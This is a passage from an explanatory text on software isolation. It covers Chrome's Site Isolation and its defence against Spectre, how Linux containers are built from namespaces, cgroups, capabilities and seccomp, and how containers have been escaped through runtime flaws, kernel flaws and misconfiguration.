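A browser can't recognise a "service", so it needs a rule it can apply mechanically. Reis and Gribble used the site as a stand-in for the program. They defined an instance as a group of pages from the same site that are connected, meaning that they can refer to each other. A page is connected to any window it opens and to any frame it contains (a frame displays one page inside another).

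All the pages in an instance have to share a process because their scripts can directly call each other's functions and change each other's pages, and JavaScript has no way to coordinate two scripts that do this at the same time. Internet Explorer and Opera ran connected windows in separate threads, and Reis and Gribble found that this let scripts interfere with each other.

Pages from different sites can safely go in separate processes, but Chrome in 2009 often kept them together. Sites are allowed a few interactions with one another, and Chrome didn't yet support these across processes, so it usually kept the same renderer when the user clicked a link to another site. It always kept a frame in the same renderer as the page around it, so a hostile page could bring the bank's page into its own process by putting it in a frame. Chrome also normally created no more than 20 renderers and then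 reused them.

This was acceptable because Reis and Gribble were trying to make the browser more reliable, and they succeeded. With Gmail loading in another tab, a right-click menu took an average of 3.3 seconds to appear when everything ran in one process, and 6 milliseconds with separate processes. They left security for later, partly because pages can embed files from other sites. Moving the bank's page to another process would achieve little if a hostile page could still request the bank's data as an "image" and receive it in its own memory.

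### Spectre

A Chrome team began work on fully separating websites in 2013, to protect against compromised renderers. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, which looks for serious flaws in all kinds of software, discovered a problem that made the work urgent. According to Reis's lecture slides, *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, the industry then spent six months preparing defences in secret.

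The problem comes from one way processors save time. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list before it reads the value there. Instead of waiting for the list's length to arrive from memory, the processor may guess that the check will succeed and read the value early. If the guess was wrong, it throws the result away. But the discarded work has already changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. An attacker can write the program so that this change depends on the value it shouldn't have read, then work out the value by timing later reads.

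This attack, called Spectre, lets a script infer data anywhere in the memory of its own process without exploiting a bug in the browser. It is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, with the attacker's code at both ends. Spectre defeats the same-origin policy because the code that compared origins ran in the same process as the data it protected.

Browser makers first tried to make the attack harder by reducing the precision of the clocks available to scripts, in some cases to a millisecond, but attackers can build other clocks or repeat the attack until the signal is strong enough. They also changed how browsers translate JavaScript into machine code, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and didn't stop every variant. Chrome's developers concluded that they had to assume a script could read everything in its process, so the remaining defence was to keep other sites' data out of that process.

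### What Chrome changed

Reis and colleagues call the new design Site Isolation. It took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code.

Most of the work involved frames, because the rendering code predated multi-process browsers and much of it assumed that all of a page's frames were in the same process. Searching a page for a word, for instance, meant going through its frames in order. With frames in different processes, the browser process has to collect and combine the matches from each renderer, without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame. Printing and screen readers needed similar changes.

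Suppose Alice logs in to her bank and then opens an attacker's recipe page. The page contains a frame that shows the bank's account page.

1. The browser process works out the recipe page's site from its address and loads the page in a renderer locked to that site.
2. The renderer finds the frame and asks the browser process to load it.
3. The browser process requests the account page, with Alice's cookies, and gives the reply to a second renderer, which it locks to the bank's site.
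4. The recipe renderer gets a placeholder for the frame. A script can use the placeholder to send the bank's page a message, which travels through the browser process, but the placeholder contains nothing from the account page.
5. Each renderer draws its own page. Another process combines the two pictures, so the recipe renderer never receives an image of Alice's balance.

If the attacker's script now uses Spectre, it can read the recipe and the placeholder. In the older design, the balance would have been in the same memory.

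An attacker who takes over the recipe renderer can also lie to the browser process, for example by claiming to be the bank and asking for its cookies. The browser process checks its own record, which shows that this renderer may act only for the recipe site, and refuses the request. It can also shut the renderer down, because a properly working renderer would never send such a request. The same record protects saved passwords and permissions such as microphone access. If the bank has forbidden other sites to put its pages in frames, a compromised renderer can no longer bypass that rule.

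### Blocking replies from other sites

The attacker can also try to get the account page by putting its address in an image tag on the recipe page. Any site may request images from any other, so the browser process sends the request, again with Alice's cookies. The renderer can't display the reply as an image because it is a web page, but by then Alice's balance would be in the attacker's process.

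Chrome therefore inspects such replies before they reach the renderer. It withholds HTML, the format of web pages, and JSON and XML, which sites commonly use for data. Pages don't need to load these from other sites as images or scripts, except for one image format based on XML.

Servers often label files wrongly. Many label their JavaScript as HTML, so a browser that relied on the labels alone would break every page that uses those scripts. Chrome therefore also checks the beginning of each file, and blocks the reply only if the contents match the label. With this check, Chrome blocks fewer than 1% of replies, compared with 20% if it used only the labels.

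When Chrome can't tell what type a file is, it lets the file through. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, but Reis and colleagues accept it to keep existing websites working. The bank can prevent this by sending a header that makes browsers rely on its file-type labels.

Images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites still enter the renderer, so Spectre can expose them. The check also applies only to the reply. The bank still receives the request with Alice's credentials, and if the request was to transfer money, withholding the reply doesn't undo the transfer. Sites therefore need their own defence against forged requests.

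### How well it worked and what it cost

Chrome received nine reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months before Site Isolation reached desktop users, and two in the six months after. Site Isolation blocked both of the later ones. The numbers are small, and some researchers may have stopped looking for bugs that no longer earned them much. Reis and colleagues expected attention to shift to attacks the design doesn't prevent. They had already seen 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites, and five that used timing to learn about a page in another process.

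Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without it.

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
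| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9–13%, much less than the increase in the number of processes, because each renderer did less work. Chrome also saves memory by letting a frame share a process with another tab from the same site. This doesn't help someone with only one tab open, and in a laboratory test one page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory.

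Separating sites slowed page loading by at most 2.25%. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting a renderer while it waits for the network, and by keeping a spare one ready. Going back or forward slowed more because those pages often load from the disk, which leaves Chrome less time to start a renderer while it waits.

With Site Isolation on, Chrome's developers could restore the precise clocks and regain some speed by removing the changes that had slowed JavaScript. But Site Isolation doesn't stop attacks that read the memory of the kernel or of other processes, such as Meltdown, which is related to Spectre. Those need fixes in the operating system and the hardware.

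### The rollout, and what phones left out

Google introduced site isolation in stages. In 2017 Chrome began separating web pages from browser extensions, which have more rights than ordinary pages. This affected only about 1% of page loads, so mistakes would do limited harm. Companies could then choose sites to isolate, and those companies filed at least 24 early bug reports. The Register's *Google's ghost busters* (2018) dates the general desktop release to Chrome 67, at the end of May 2018. gHacks' *Enable Site Isolation in Chrome for Android* reports that Google turned on site isolation for 99% of desktop installations and kept the other 1% for comparison.

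That release protected against Spectre, but the browser process did not yet check everything a compromised renderer might request. Chromium's *Site Isolation* dates the defence against compromised renderers to Chrome 77, in 2019.

Chrome left phones out at first because they have less memory, and because Android often shuts down background pages, which leaves fewer processes to share. Since version 77, Chrome on Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory has isolated the sites that people log in to, which uses 3–5% more memory. All other sites share unlocked renderers. The browser process stops an unlocked renderer from getting an isolated site's data, but a hostile page can still attack the sites that share its process. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome doesn't isolate sites on Android phones with less memory or on iPhones, where it has to work within the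 limits of Apple's browser engine, and web pages shown inside other Android apps aren't isolated either.

On desktops, Chrome is now moving from isolating sites to isolating origins, so that `www.bank.example` and `cards.bank.example` would get separate processes. This became practical once Chrome stopped letting pages change `document.domain` by default. Google's *Chrome 141 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025) announced a gradual rollout, on by default only for machines with at least 4 GB of memory. Microsoft's Edge, which is built on Chromium, has offered administrators the same setting since Edge 141.

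Firefox took longer. It used to spread all websites across eight shared processes. In April 2018 its developer, Mozilla, started a project called Fission to separate them, and the desktop rollout began three years later (The Hacker News, 2021). On Android, a Mozilla (2026) employee explained in August that the standard release had the new architecture but left the separation of websites turned off. Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026) had therefore overstated the change in January by announcing that version 147 had the same safeguards as the desktop browser. Users could opt in to a version that isolates only "high value" sites. Mozilla intends to make isolation the default, but in November users were still asking whether it had.

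### Where the check belongs

Site Isolation made the individual website the principal, in place of the user or the web as a whole. It also made the browser process, rather than the renderer, responsible for identifying which site is making a request, because an attacker may control the renderer but usually doesn't control the browser process. Reis advises other developers to put trust boundaries where process boundaries are, so that the operating system and hardware can help enforce them.

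The move made the browser process more complicated, because it now has to work out the right site for every page, including odd cases such as blank pages and pages that a script creates. A mistake puts two sites in the same process. Reis and colleagues describe one such bug, in which an attacker used a script-generated address to get into a victim site's renderer. The record also covers only what renderers do. If Alice lets an AI agent use both her bank and the recipe site, the agent can carry data from one to the other, so something other than the record has to limit which sites the agent may use.

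## What is a Linux container made of?

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes started with several separate kernel features switched on. The kernel has no single object called a container. Namespaces give the processes their own view of the machine, cgroups limit how much of it they can use, and other features remove most of root's powers and block some system calls. A container applies these features to a complete application and everything it starts, whereas Chrome's Linux sandbox applies a few of them to a renderer, which is only one part of a browser.

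FreeBSD's kernel, by contrast, keeps one record for each jail and attaches it to every process inside. *Make containers kernel objects* (Howells, 2017) proposed something similar for Linux. The Linux kernel sometimes has to start a helper program itself, for instance to look up another machine's address. If a process in a container caused the lookup, the kernel should use that container's helper and network settings. It can't identify them, because the settings belong to one namespace and the helper's files to another, and the kernel has no record that both namespaces belong to the same container. Howells's solution was a system call that would create a container and return a descriptor for it.

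Other developers objected that people build containers in too many ways. Frazelle (2017) replied to Howells that not every container uses every namespace. When the proposal came back in 2019, James Bottomley, who comments on the news site LWN as jejb (2019), argued in *Containers as kernel objects — again* that any official definition would exclude somebody. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, lets several containers share one network namespace. That arrangement didn't fit well with LXC, an older container tool, and neither tool's approach fitted the containers Bottomley used to build software for other types of processor.

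Linux still has no container object. Whoever starts a container chooses which features to apply, and the kernel gives no warning if they leave one out.

### Namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes its own copy of something that all processes on the machine would otherwise share, such as the list of process numbers. The Linux man-pages entry *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, and Arch Linux's manual for the `clone` system call gives the kernel versions that introduced most of them.

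| Namespace | What its processes have to themselves | Linux version |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The tree of mounted file systems | 2.4.19 (2002) |
| UTS | The machine's host name | 2.6.19 (2006) |
| IPC | Some kinds of shared memory and message queues | 2.6.19 (2006) |
| PID | Process numbers, starting again at 1 | 2.6.24 (2008) |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | 2.6.24 (2008), complete by about 2.6.29 |
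| User | User IDs, including a root of their own | 3.8 (2013) |
| Cgroup | The view of where they sit among the machine's cgroups | 4.6 (2016) |
| Time | Clocks that count from startup, but not the date | 5.6 (2020) |

The mount namespace came first and was partly inspired by Plan 9, a research system from Bell Labs, according to Randal. A new mount namespace starts as a copy of the old one, so at first it hides nothing. Its processes can then build a different file tree by mounting and unmounting directories, without affecting processes outside the namespace.

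The plan for most of the others dates from 2006. Eric Biederman worked on clusters, groups of cheap computers that do the job of a supercomputer, and wanted to move a running program from one machine to another. But a program stores its process number, and on the new machine another process might already have that number. In *Multiple Instances of the Global Linux Namespaces*, Biederman proposed letting two things on one machine have the same name, as long as they were in different namespaces. The same change would make a good jail. Two years before Chrome came out, Biederman also suggested using it for desktop programs such as web browsers, so that an attacker who took one over could only browse the web and draw in a window.

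Several projects had already built jails for Linux, but none of their code was fit to merge into the main kernel. Biederman estimated that the work would touch 10,000 to 20,000 of the roughly 130,000 lines in the kernel's core, and he expected its developers to reject a single patch of that size because nobody could review it. So the plan was to add one namespace at a time, which helps explain why Linux ended up with separate pieces instead of a container object. User namespaces, the last of that series, were not finished until 2013. Of the ten namespaces Biederman identified, seven now exist. Linux has no device namespace because Biederman thought it would be enough to stop containers from creating device files.

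Process numbers caused the most argument. The first process in a new PID namespace is number 1 inside it but also needs a number outside, so that its parent can refer to it. It might be 1 inside the container and 48213 on the host. Processes inside can't signal processes outside, because they have no numbers for them. When process 1 exits, the kernel kills the other processes in the namespace, so one signal can stop a container, a feature the first jails lacked.

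Every network device belongs to exactly one network namespace, and a new namespace has only a loopback device, which connects a machine to itself. To give a container access to the network, the host creates a pair of virtual devices that work like the two ends of a cable and moves one into the container's namespace. Without this connection, the stranger's code in Alice's viewer can't send her SSH key to another machine, even if it reads the key. Two containers with separate network namespaces can both run a web server on port 80.

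A process can create namespaces for a new child with `clone`, move itself into new ones with `unshare`, or join existing ones with `setns`. Administrators use `setns` to open a shell inside a running container.

Creating most types of namespace takes a privilege that ordinary users don't have. Without this restriction, Alice could create a mount namespace, put a password file she had written in the usual place, and run `su`, a root-owned set-user-ID program that lets people become root if they know the password. `su` would check her password against her own file and make her root. It would be another confused deputy, and Linux needed user namespaces to get around this problem.

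### Root inside, nobody outside

A user namespace translates user IDs. Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* describes the map as lines of three numbers, which give the first UID inside, the first UID outside and the length of the range. Suppose the host sets up a container with this line:

```
0 100000 65536
```

To get the host's UID, the kernel adds 100,000 to the container's UID, for any UID from 0 to 65535.

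| UID in the container | UID on the host |
|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 100000 |
| 1000 | 101000 |
| 65535 | 165535 |
| None | 1001 (Alice) |

If Alice's home directory is included in the container by mistake, a program running as the container's root can find her key and try to open it. The kernel translates UID 0 to 100000 and compares that with the key's owner, 1001. Neither the owner nor the group matches, so the kernel uses the last three permission bits, which give other users no access. Real root would skip this check, but the container's root can skip it only for files whose owner and group are both in the map.

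Watt had suggested much the same arithmetic for chroot environments in 1983.

Within its own namespaces, the container's root can do most of what root normally does, such as changing the host name or mounting some kinds of file system. It can't load code into the kernel, create device files or set the machine's date, because these affect the whole machine and aren't tied to any namespace.

Since 2013 an unprivileged user has been able to create a user namespace and then create the other types of namespace inside it. The trick with `su` no longer works, because the real root has no UID in the new namespace and the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit on root's files there. Chrome now uses unprivileged user namespaces to build its Linux sandbox without a root-owned helper.

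However, Alice on her own can map only her own UID. Her map would be `0 1001 1`, and a program that appears to be root inside would still access files as Alice, so it could read her key if the key were in its file tree. The process that writes the map needs privileges outside the namespace to map a range of UIDs, so tools for ordinary users normally call a small privileged program to do it.

User namespaces are awkward when a container has to share files with the host. Another participant in jejb's discussion described a service that kept its files in a host directory under UID 5000. A single mapping line that preserves that number, `0 0 5001`, also makes the container's root the real root on the host. Using several lines avoids this, but then someone has to plan the numbers for every container. Since 2021 the kernel can instead translate file owners for a single mounted directory, which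 removes much of the difficulty.

Bottomley thought in 2019 that the great majority of containers ran without a user namespace. In those containers, root is also UID 0 on the host, so other features have to restrain it.

### What namespaces don't restrict

Namespaces control what a process can name. A process can also do harm without naming anything it shouldn't, and some of the things that root can change have no namespace. Suppose a hostile program runs as root in a container without a user namespace:

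| What the program tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Open Alice's SSH key | The mount namespace, where the path doesn't exist |
| Kill a process on the host | The PID namespace |
| Use up all the machine's memory | A cgroup limit |
| Set the machine's date | A missing Linux capability |
| Exploit a kernel bug in a rarely used system call | The seccomp filter, if it blocks that call |

Cgroups, short for control groups, began at Google, where Paul Menage and Rohit Seth first called them "process containers". Silicon UK dates their arrival to Linux 2.6.24, the version that also brought PID namespaces. The kernel presents each cgroup as a directory, and an administrator limits the group's resources by writing to files in it. Writing `536870912` to `memory.max` limits the group to 512 MB. If its processes need more and the kernel can't free any of the memory they hold, the kernel kills one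 of them. Writing `50000 100000` to `cpu.max` gives the group 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, or half of one processor. `pids.max` limits the number of processes, so a program that keeps starting copies of itself soon gets errors, and the rest of the machine keeps working.

This addresses Watt's complaint about guests who slow down the whole machine. It only partly addresses Ritchie's, about a loop that creates directories until the disk is full. Cgroups can limit how fast a group reads and writes, but limiting how much disk space it fills requires a separate quota.

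Linux capabilities divide root's powers into about 40 pieces. They follow a draft from the POSIX project, which writes common standards for Unix systems. The project withdrew the draft in 1998, but Linux adopted the feature the next year. Each capability is a flag that lets a process perform a type of action. `CAP_KILL`, for example, lets a process signal any process it can name, whoever owns it. Despite the name, Linux capabilities are therefore different from object capabilities, each of which is a handle for one resource.

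Docker, the most widely known container system, gives a container's root user 14 of these flags by default. These include the flags for changing a file's owner and using low-numbered network ports, which ordinary server software needs. Docker withholds the flags for setting the clock and loading kernel code, as well as `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a catch-all that covers mounting file systems and creating most namespaces.

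Kamp and Watson had rejected this way of dividing root's powers for FreeBSD, partly because finer privileges give administrators more to get wrong. Bottomley's experience suggests this concern was reasonable. When an application doesn't work in a standard container, many people add privileges until it does, which Bottomley called a huge source of security problems.

The seccomp filter instead reduces the kernel's attack surface by restricting system calls. Docker's default filter is an allowlist that includes most system calls and blocks the rest. Some of the blocked calls would change resources that have no namespace. Others are old or obscure, and few applications need them.

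The filter also refuses attempts to create new namespaces. The older `clone` call passes the types of namespace as bits in a number, which a filter can check. The newer `clone3` passes the address of a block of memory that contains them, and a seccomp filter can't follow an address. Docker's filter therefore answers `clone3` with the error that means the kernel has no such call. Programs then fall back on `clone`, which the filter can check.

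Many systems also add SELinux or AppArmor rules, which still apply if a program finds a way to refer to a file outside its container.

### From an image to a running process

Applications for containers come as images. An image contains the application's files, stored in layers that are each an archive, and a description of how to start the program. An image of Alice's viewer might have one layer with a minimal Linux system, a second with the libraries for displaying documents, and a third with the viewer. If two layers contain a file with the same path, the file in the upper layer hides the one in the lower layer. An upper layer can delete a file from a lower layer by including a marker with that file's name.

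The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body, publishes the common specifications for all this. They separate the work into downloading an image, unpacking it into a "bundle", and running the bundle. A bundle is a directory that contains the unpacked files and a configuration file, `config.json`. For the viewer, a shortened configuration could look like this:

```json
{
  "process": {
    "args": ["/usr/bin/viewer", "/stranger.pdf"],
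    "user": { "uid": 1000, "gid": 1000 },
    "capabilities": {},
    "noNewPrivileges": true
  },
  "root": { "path": "rootfs", "readonly": true },
  "mounts": [
    { "destination": "/stranger.pdf",
      "source": "/srv/incoming/stranger.pdf",
      "options": ["bind", "ro"] }
  ],
  "linux": {
    "namespaces": [
      { "type": "mount" }, { "type": "pid" }, { "type": "network" },
      { "type": "ipc" }, { "type": "uts" }, { "type": "user" }
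    ],
    "uidMappings": [
      { "containerID": 0, "hostID": 100000, "size": 65536 }
    ],
    "resources": {
      "memory": { "limit": 536870912 },
      "pids": { "limit": 100 }
    }
  }
}
```

A full version would also need a map for group IDs, a seccomp filter and a connection to Alice's display. The `mounts` entry makes one host file available read-only inside the container.

Starting a container usually involves two programs. A high-level runtime such as containerd manages images, and a low-level runtime such as runc interacts with the kernel.

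1. containerd downloads the layers from a registry, a server that stores images. It checks each layer against a hash, a short code computed from the contents. The hash shows that the layer is the one the image lists, but not that its author was honest.
2. containerd unpacks the layers and stacks them into a single file tree, with an empty writable layer on top for any changes. Containers made from the same image share the lower layers on disk.
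3. containerd writes `config.json` and calls runc.
4. runc creates a cgroup with the limits in the configuration and starts a new process in it.
5. The new process enters its namespaces. The kernel always creates the user namespace first, so the process has root's powers over the others. runc writes the UID map from outside.
6. The process mounts the viewer's file tree, the stranger's file and a fresh `/proc` that lists only the container's own processes. It then calls `pivot_root`, which makes the new tree the root of the whole mount namespace, and unmounts the old one.
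7. The process gives up its capabilities, switches to UID 1000 and installs the seccomp filter. This has to come late, because the earlier steps need the powers it removes.
8. The process replaces runc's code with the viewer. The viewer is now process 1 in its container and UID 101000 on the host.

Step 6 protects against the old escapes better than `chroot` does, because the host's tree is no longer mounted in the namespace after `pivot_root`. A runtime still has to avoid leaving a file descriptor open to a host directory.

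When the stranger's code takes over this viewer, it can read the stranger's own file and the files in the container image. It can't find Alice's key, would lack permission to read it anyway, and has no network access. Docker's default settings are looser. They connect the container to the internet and start the program as whatever user the image names, often root, without a user namespace.

### Why Docker spread

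LXC, released in 2008, was the first widely used tool to combine namespaces, cgroups and Linux capabilities from the standard kernel. Earlier tools, such as Virtuozzo and Linux-VServer, needed a modified kernel. Docker's developers built their first version on LXC in 2013. A year later they replaced LXC with their own code, which used the same kernel features, so Docker still isolated programs in much the same way.

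Most developers cared mainly about Docker's images. A program often depends on particular versions of dozens of libraries, so it may work on the developer's laptop but fail on a server that has different ones. With Docker, a developer writes a text file listing the steps for building the application, runs them once to make an image, and uploads the image to a registry. Anyone can then start the application with one command and get the same files. A jail or an LXC container could hold the same application, but its administrator usually had to install and maintain a system inside it.

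The security record also suggests that isolation wasn't the first priority. Randal points out that early container systems had vulnerabilities their developers could have prevented, and infers that security may not have been a main concern at first. If Bottomley was right about how many users gave their containers real root, users don't seem to have insisted on security either. This applies to the wave of Docker adoption, not to the hosting companies, which had long rented out containers to customers they couldn't trust.

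Speed also helped, though how much is less clear. In *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines*, Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that published studies generally associate containers with faster startup, smaller images and more applications per machine. Randal thinks this reputation may be undeserved. She cites a 2015 comparison in which neither Docker nor a virtual machine noticeably slowed the processor or used much extra memory, but the virtual machine had 40% more overhead when reading and writing data.

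By 2014 Docker dominated the market, which worried companies that depended on it. That December a rival, CoreOS, announced its own runtime after publicly criticising Docker's, as eWeek's *Open Container Initiative Specifications Reach 1.0 Milestone* recounts. The companies settled on common standards and founded the Open Container Initiative (OCI) under the Linux Foundation in June 2015. Docker separated out its low-level runtime as runc, and in 2016 Docker and CoreOS merged their image formats. Version 1.0 of the runtime and image specifications followed in July 2017, having taken twice as long as planned. According to the OCI's *Release notices*, a specification for how registries distribute images reached 1.0 in 2021.

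These standards let an administrator replace the runtime without changing the image. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Runtime Spec v1.3* (2025) lists several alternatives to runc. Crun and youki use the same kernel features as runc, while gVisor and Kata Containers put an extra layer between the application and the host's kernel.

### Did containers come from chroot?

Histories of containers usually begin in 1979 with chroot, which hid only files and did not separate processes. Because a container combines several technologies, Randal dates it from the oldest of them, which in Randal's view is the capability system Dennis and Van Horn described in the mid-1960s.

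Capability systems built isolation into the operating system and the hardware instead of simulating a second computer, and containers take the same approach. Randal also compares nested user namespaces to Dennis and Van Horn's increasingly restricted subprocesses. Soon after Dennis and Van Horn's work, Ackerman and Plummer at MIT added capabilities for files, which Randal calls a precursor of file system namespaces.

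But Biederman, one of the people who wrote the code, summed up the aim in *Multiple instances of the process id namespace* (2006) as "Essentially making chroot everything it could be". Biederman's paper from the same year lists chroot jails, BSD jails and Solaris containers as earlier attempts at the idea, and the jail system call ran the chroot code. The OCI's *Linux Container Configuration* still lists "filesystem jails" among the features a container uses.

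The link through Linux capabilities is also weaker than the shared name suggests. Randal acknowledges that their implementation was entirely different from that of the early capability systems, and that the POSIX draft left out small domains of access and a default of no privileges, both crucial parts of those systems. The developers of containers therefore seem more likely to have been copying chroot and jails. Randal's account does show that people tried to isolate programs without virtual machines before chroot, and that these earlier attempts were in some ways stricter.

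Capability systems were stricter than containers mainly about ambient authority. A process in a capability system could use only the handles it held, whereas a process in a container opens files by name and can use all of its UID's rights on anything in its file tree.

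## How strong a boundary is a container?

A container keeps most programs away from the rest of the machine, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a serious bug in that kernel can expose them all. Suppose the stranger's code has taken over Alice's viewer in a strict container like the one configured above. The code can't reach her key or the network, but it can make system calls, and each call that the seccomp filter allows runs kernel code on arguments the stranger chose.

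The kernel keeps every process's UID, Linux capabilities and namespaces in its own memory. If a bug in the kernel code that handles an allowed system call lets the stranger's code change them, that code can become root on the host and see the host's files. The container's layers then fail together, because the kernel uses the same memory to enforce them all.

The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines of code in 2025, compared with about 12,500 in Ritchie's Unix. Most of that code is drivers for hardware that any one machine doesn't have, but the rest is still far more than reviewers could check line by line. Besides kernel bugs, the runtime that sets up a container can have flaws, and an administrator can choose settings that remove most of the boundary.

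### Runtime flaws

runc, the program that starts most containers, has an awkward job. It runs as root on the host, but to start a program it has to work for a moment inside the container, among files that an attacker may control.

In February 2019, researchers showed that a hostile container could overwrite runc's program file on the host, because the container could reach that file whenever runc entered it. The attacker's version would run as root the next time somebody started a container. Ritchie had warned of the same danger with set-user-ID programs that other users can write to. runc's developers responded by making runc enter containers from a protected copy of itself.

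The January 2024 flaw in runc resembled an old chroot escape. runc left a file descriptor for a host directory open while it launched the container's program, so the program could start with a working directory outside the container's root. The fixed version closes such descriptors and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

Three more flaws followed in November 2025. Some entries in `/proc` control settings for the whole machine, so runc covers them or makes them read-only before the program starts. All three let an attacker get around this protection, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) from CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes. runc had relied on certain files in the container being what they appeared to be, but another process could swap them while runc was working. Janus had the same gap between checking a name and using it. runc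 now checks the file it has actually opened. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of the three flaws to an incomplete fix for a 2019 bug.

Exploiting the 2025 flaws required some control over how a container started. CNCF mentions custom mount settings, which can come from the text file that describes how to build an image. The stranger's code in Alice's viewer arrives after the container has started, so it could have exploited the flaws only if it could also get another container started. A service that builds images for anyone who uploads a description was much more exposed.

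Early Docker had similar flaws. Combe and colleagues, whose study Randal cites, examined those found in Docker and its container library in 2014 and 2015. Most were in file isolation and let attackers gain privileges when Docker ran as root. The code has changed a lot since then, but runc's later flaws also involved files exposed across the container boundary.

Runtime flaws are at least fairly easy to repair. In this case, administrators could replace runc without replacing the kernel. Aleksa Sarai, runc's maintainer, says in a notice quoted by Polatel (2025) that an advisory went to vendors on 16 October, about three weeks before the public announcement. BeyondMachines' *container escape vulnerabilities discovered in runc container runtime* reports that Amazon Web Services released updates for its container services on 5 November.

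### Kernel flaws

A flaw called Copy Fail, made public on 29 April 2026, affected the page cache, which few users of containers would have thought of as shared. The kernel uses this cache to keep the contents of recently used files in memory, so that programs reading the same file can use one copy. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori, with help from AI analysis. Lee found that a process could change the cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read.

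The flaw dated from 2017 and was in the kernel's interface for encryption, which a container with default settings could reach. Containers made from one image share its layers, so an attacker in one container could alter a program that another was about to run. Docker warned that the changes would be visible to the host and every other container using the same file. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism.

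Kernel developers committed a fix on 1 April, nine days after they received the report. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* notes that a working exploit was public within a day of the disclosure. A fix protects a machine only after its Linux distribution has released a new kernel and somebody has installed it, usually with a restart. Some administrators take years to install a fix. In June 2026, CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* warned that attackers were still escaping from containers through a cgroups flaw fixed in 2022.

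Docker could advise administrators to block the encryption interface while they waited for a new kernel, but GhostLock, another 2026 flaw, had no such workaround. It was in the code that makes one thread wait for another. While cleaning up after a failed operation, the kernel cleared a pointer belonging to the wrong thread, so it kept using memory it had already released. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* says that an attacker needed only regular threading calls. A seccomp filter that blocked those calls would stop most modern programs from working. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, reported that its exploit worked 97% of the time and could escape from a container. Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* adds that the container needed no special Linux capabilities. Linux 7.1 fixes the flaw.

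A tiny mistake in the kernel can let a program escape its container. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes an escape caused by one misplaced exclamation mark in the kernel's firewall code. The mark reversed a condition, so when the kernel undid a failed change, it skipped the entries it should have restored. Developers fixed the bug in February 2026 by editing a single line.

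Old code can also become reachable when developers reorganise the kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a flaw in networking code for IBM mainframes. Few people had examined that code, since it couldn't run on an ordinary PC until a redesign made that possible. An AI system from the company XBOW found the flaw. It exposes the host if a container has the Linux capability for managing networks, which Docker withholds by default but many administrators add.

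Cybernews also reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities had been published by that point in 2026. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel project assigns an identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of those bugs don't help anyone escape from a container. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* gives a better idea of the danger. It has nine entries dated from mid-May to early July 2026, all with public exploit code, and marks two as in use by attackers.

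Depthfirst, a company that sells AI security tools, concluded that containers are "no longer a security boundary". That is a sensible assumption for a machine that constantly runs strangers' code, but it is too strong for a business that runs its own software, where a container still stops an attacker who has no working kernel exploit.

### Configuration errors

A container provides almost no isolation if a program inside it can control Docker. Docker's background service normally runs as root and accepts commands through a socket that appears as a file on the host. Administrators sometimes mount this file inside a container so that a program there can monitor or start other containers. Any process that can write to the socket can then start a new container with access to the whole host. Docker is designed to accept these commands, so there is no bug to patch. Administrators can prevent this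 by leaving the socket out of the container, or by putting a broker in front of it that passes on only the requests the program needs.

Privileged mode causes a similar problem, because a single option gives the container every Linux capability and access to the host's devices, and turns off the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile. People often use it because a program needs one device, but they could grant access to that device alone. Privileged mode also makes other flaws easier to exploit. When a bug appeared in July 2026 in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) told Ubuntu users that unprivileged containers lacked the permissions to exploit it. It said that privileged containers might have those permissions and "should not be considered safe".

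Combe and colleagues had already noticed that users could weaken Docker's reasonable defaults with standard command-line options, and Bottomley's experience suggests that many do.

### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces map the root user in a container to an unprivileged user on the host, which would have made many of the failures above less serious. For example, the sensitive files in `/proc` belong to the host's root, so a container's root user that is really UID 100000 on the host can't write to them, even if runc leaves them uncovered. BeyondMachines calls user namespaces the most effective mitigation for the runc flaws of 2025.

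Running containers without real root helps less against kernel bugs. In *CVE-2026-31431*, a forum discussion of the Copy Fail bug in such containers, a commenter called amluto pointed out that the published exploit had no useful effect there, but that its forbidden write to the page cache still succeeded. A different exploit might have used that write.

The objection to user namespaces is that they expose more of the kernel. For decades only root could configure firewalls or mount file systems, and the programmers who wrote that code often assumed that its callers already controlled the machine. An ordinary user who becomes root inside a user namespace can call the same code. Randal lists four flaws from 2014 to 2018 that arose this way.

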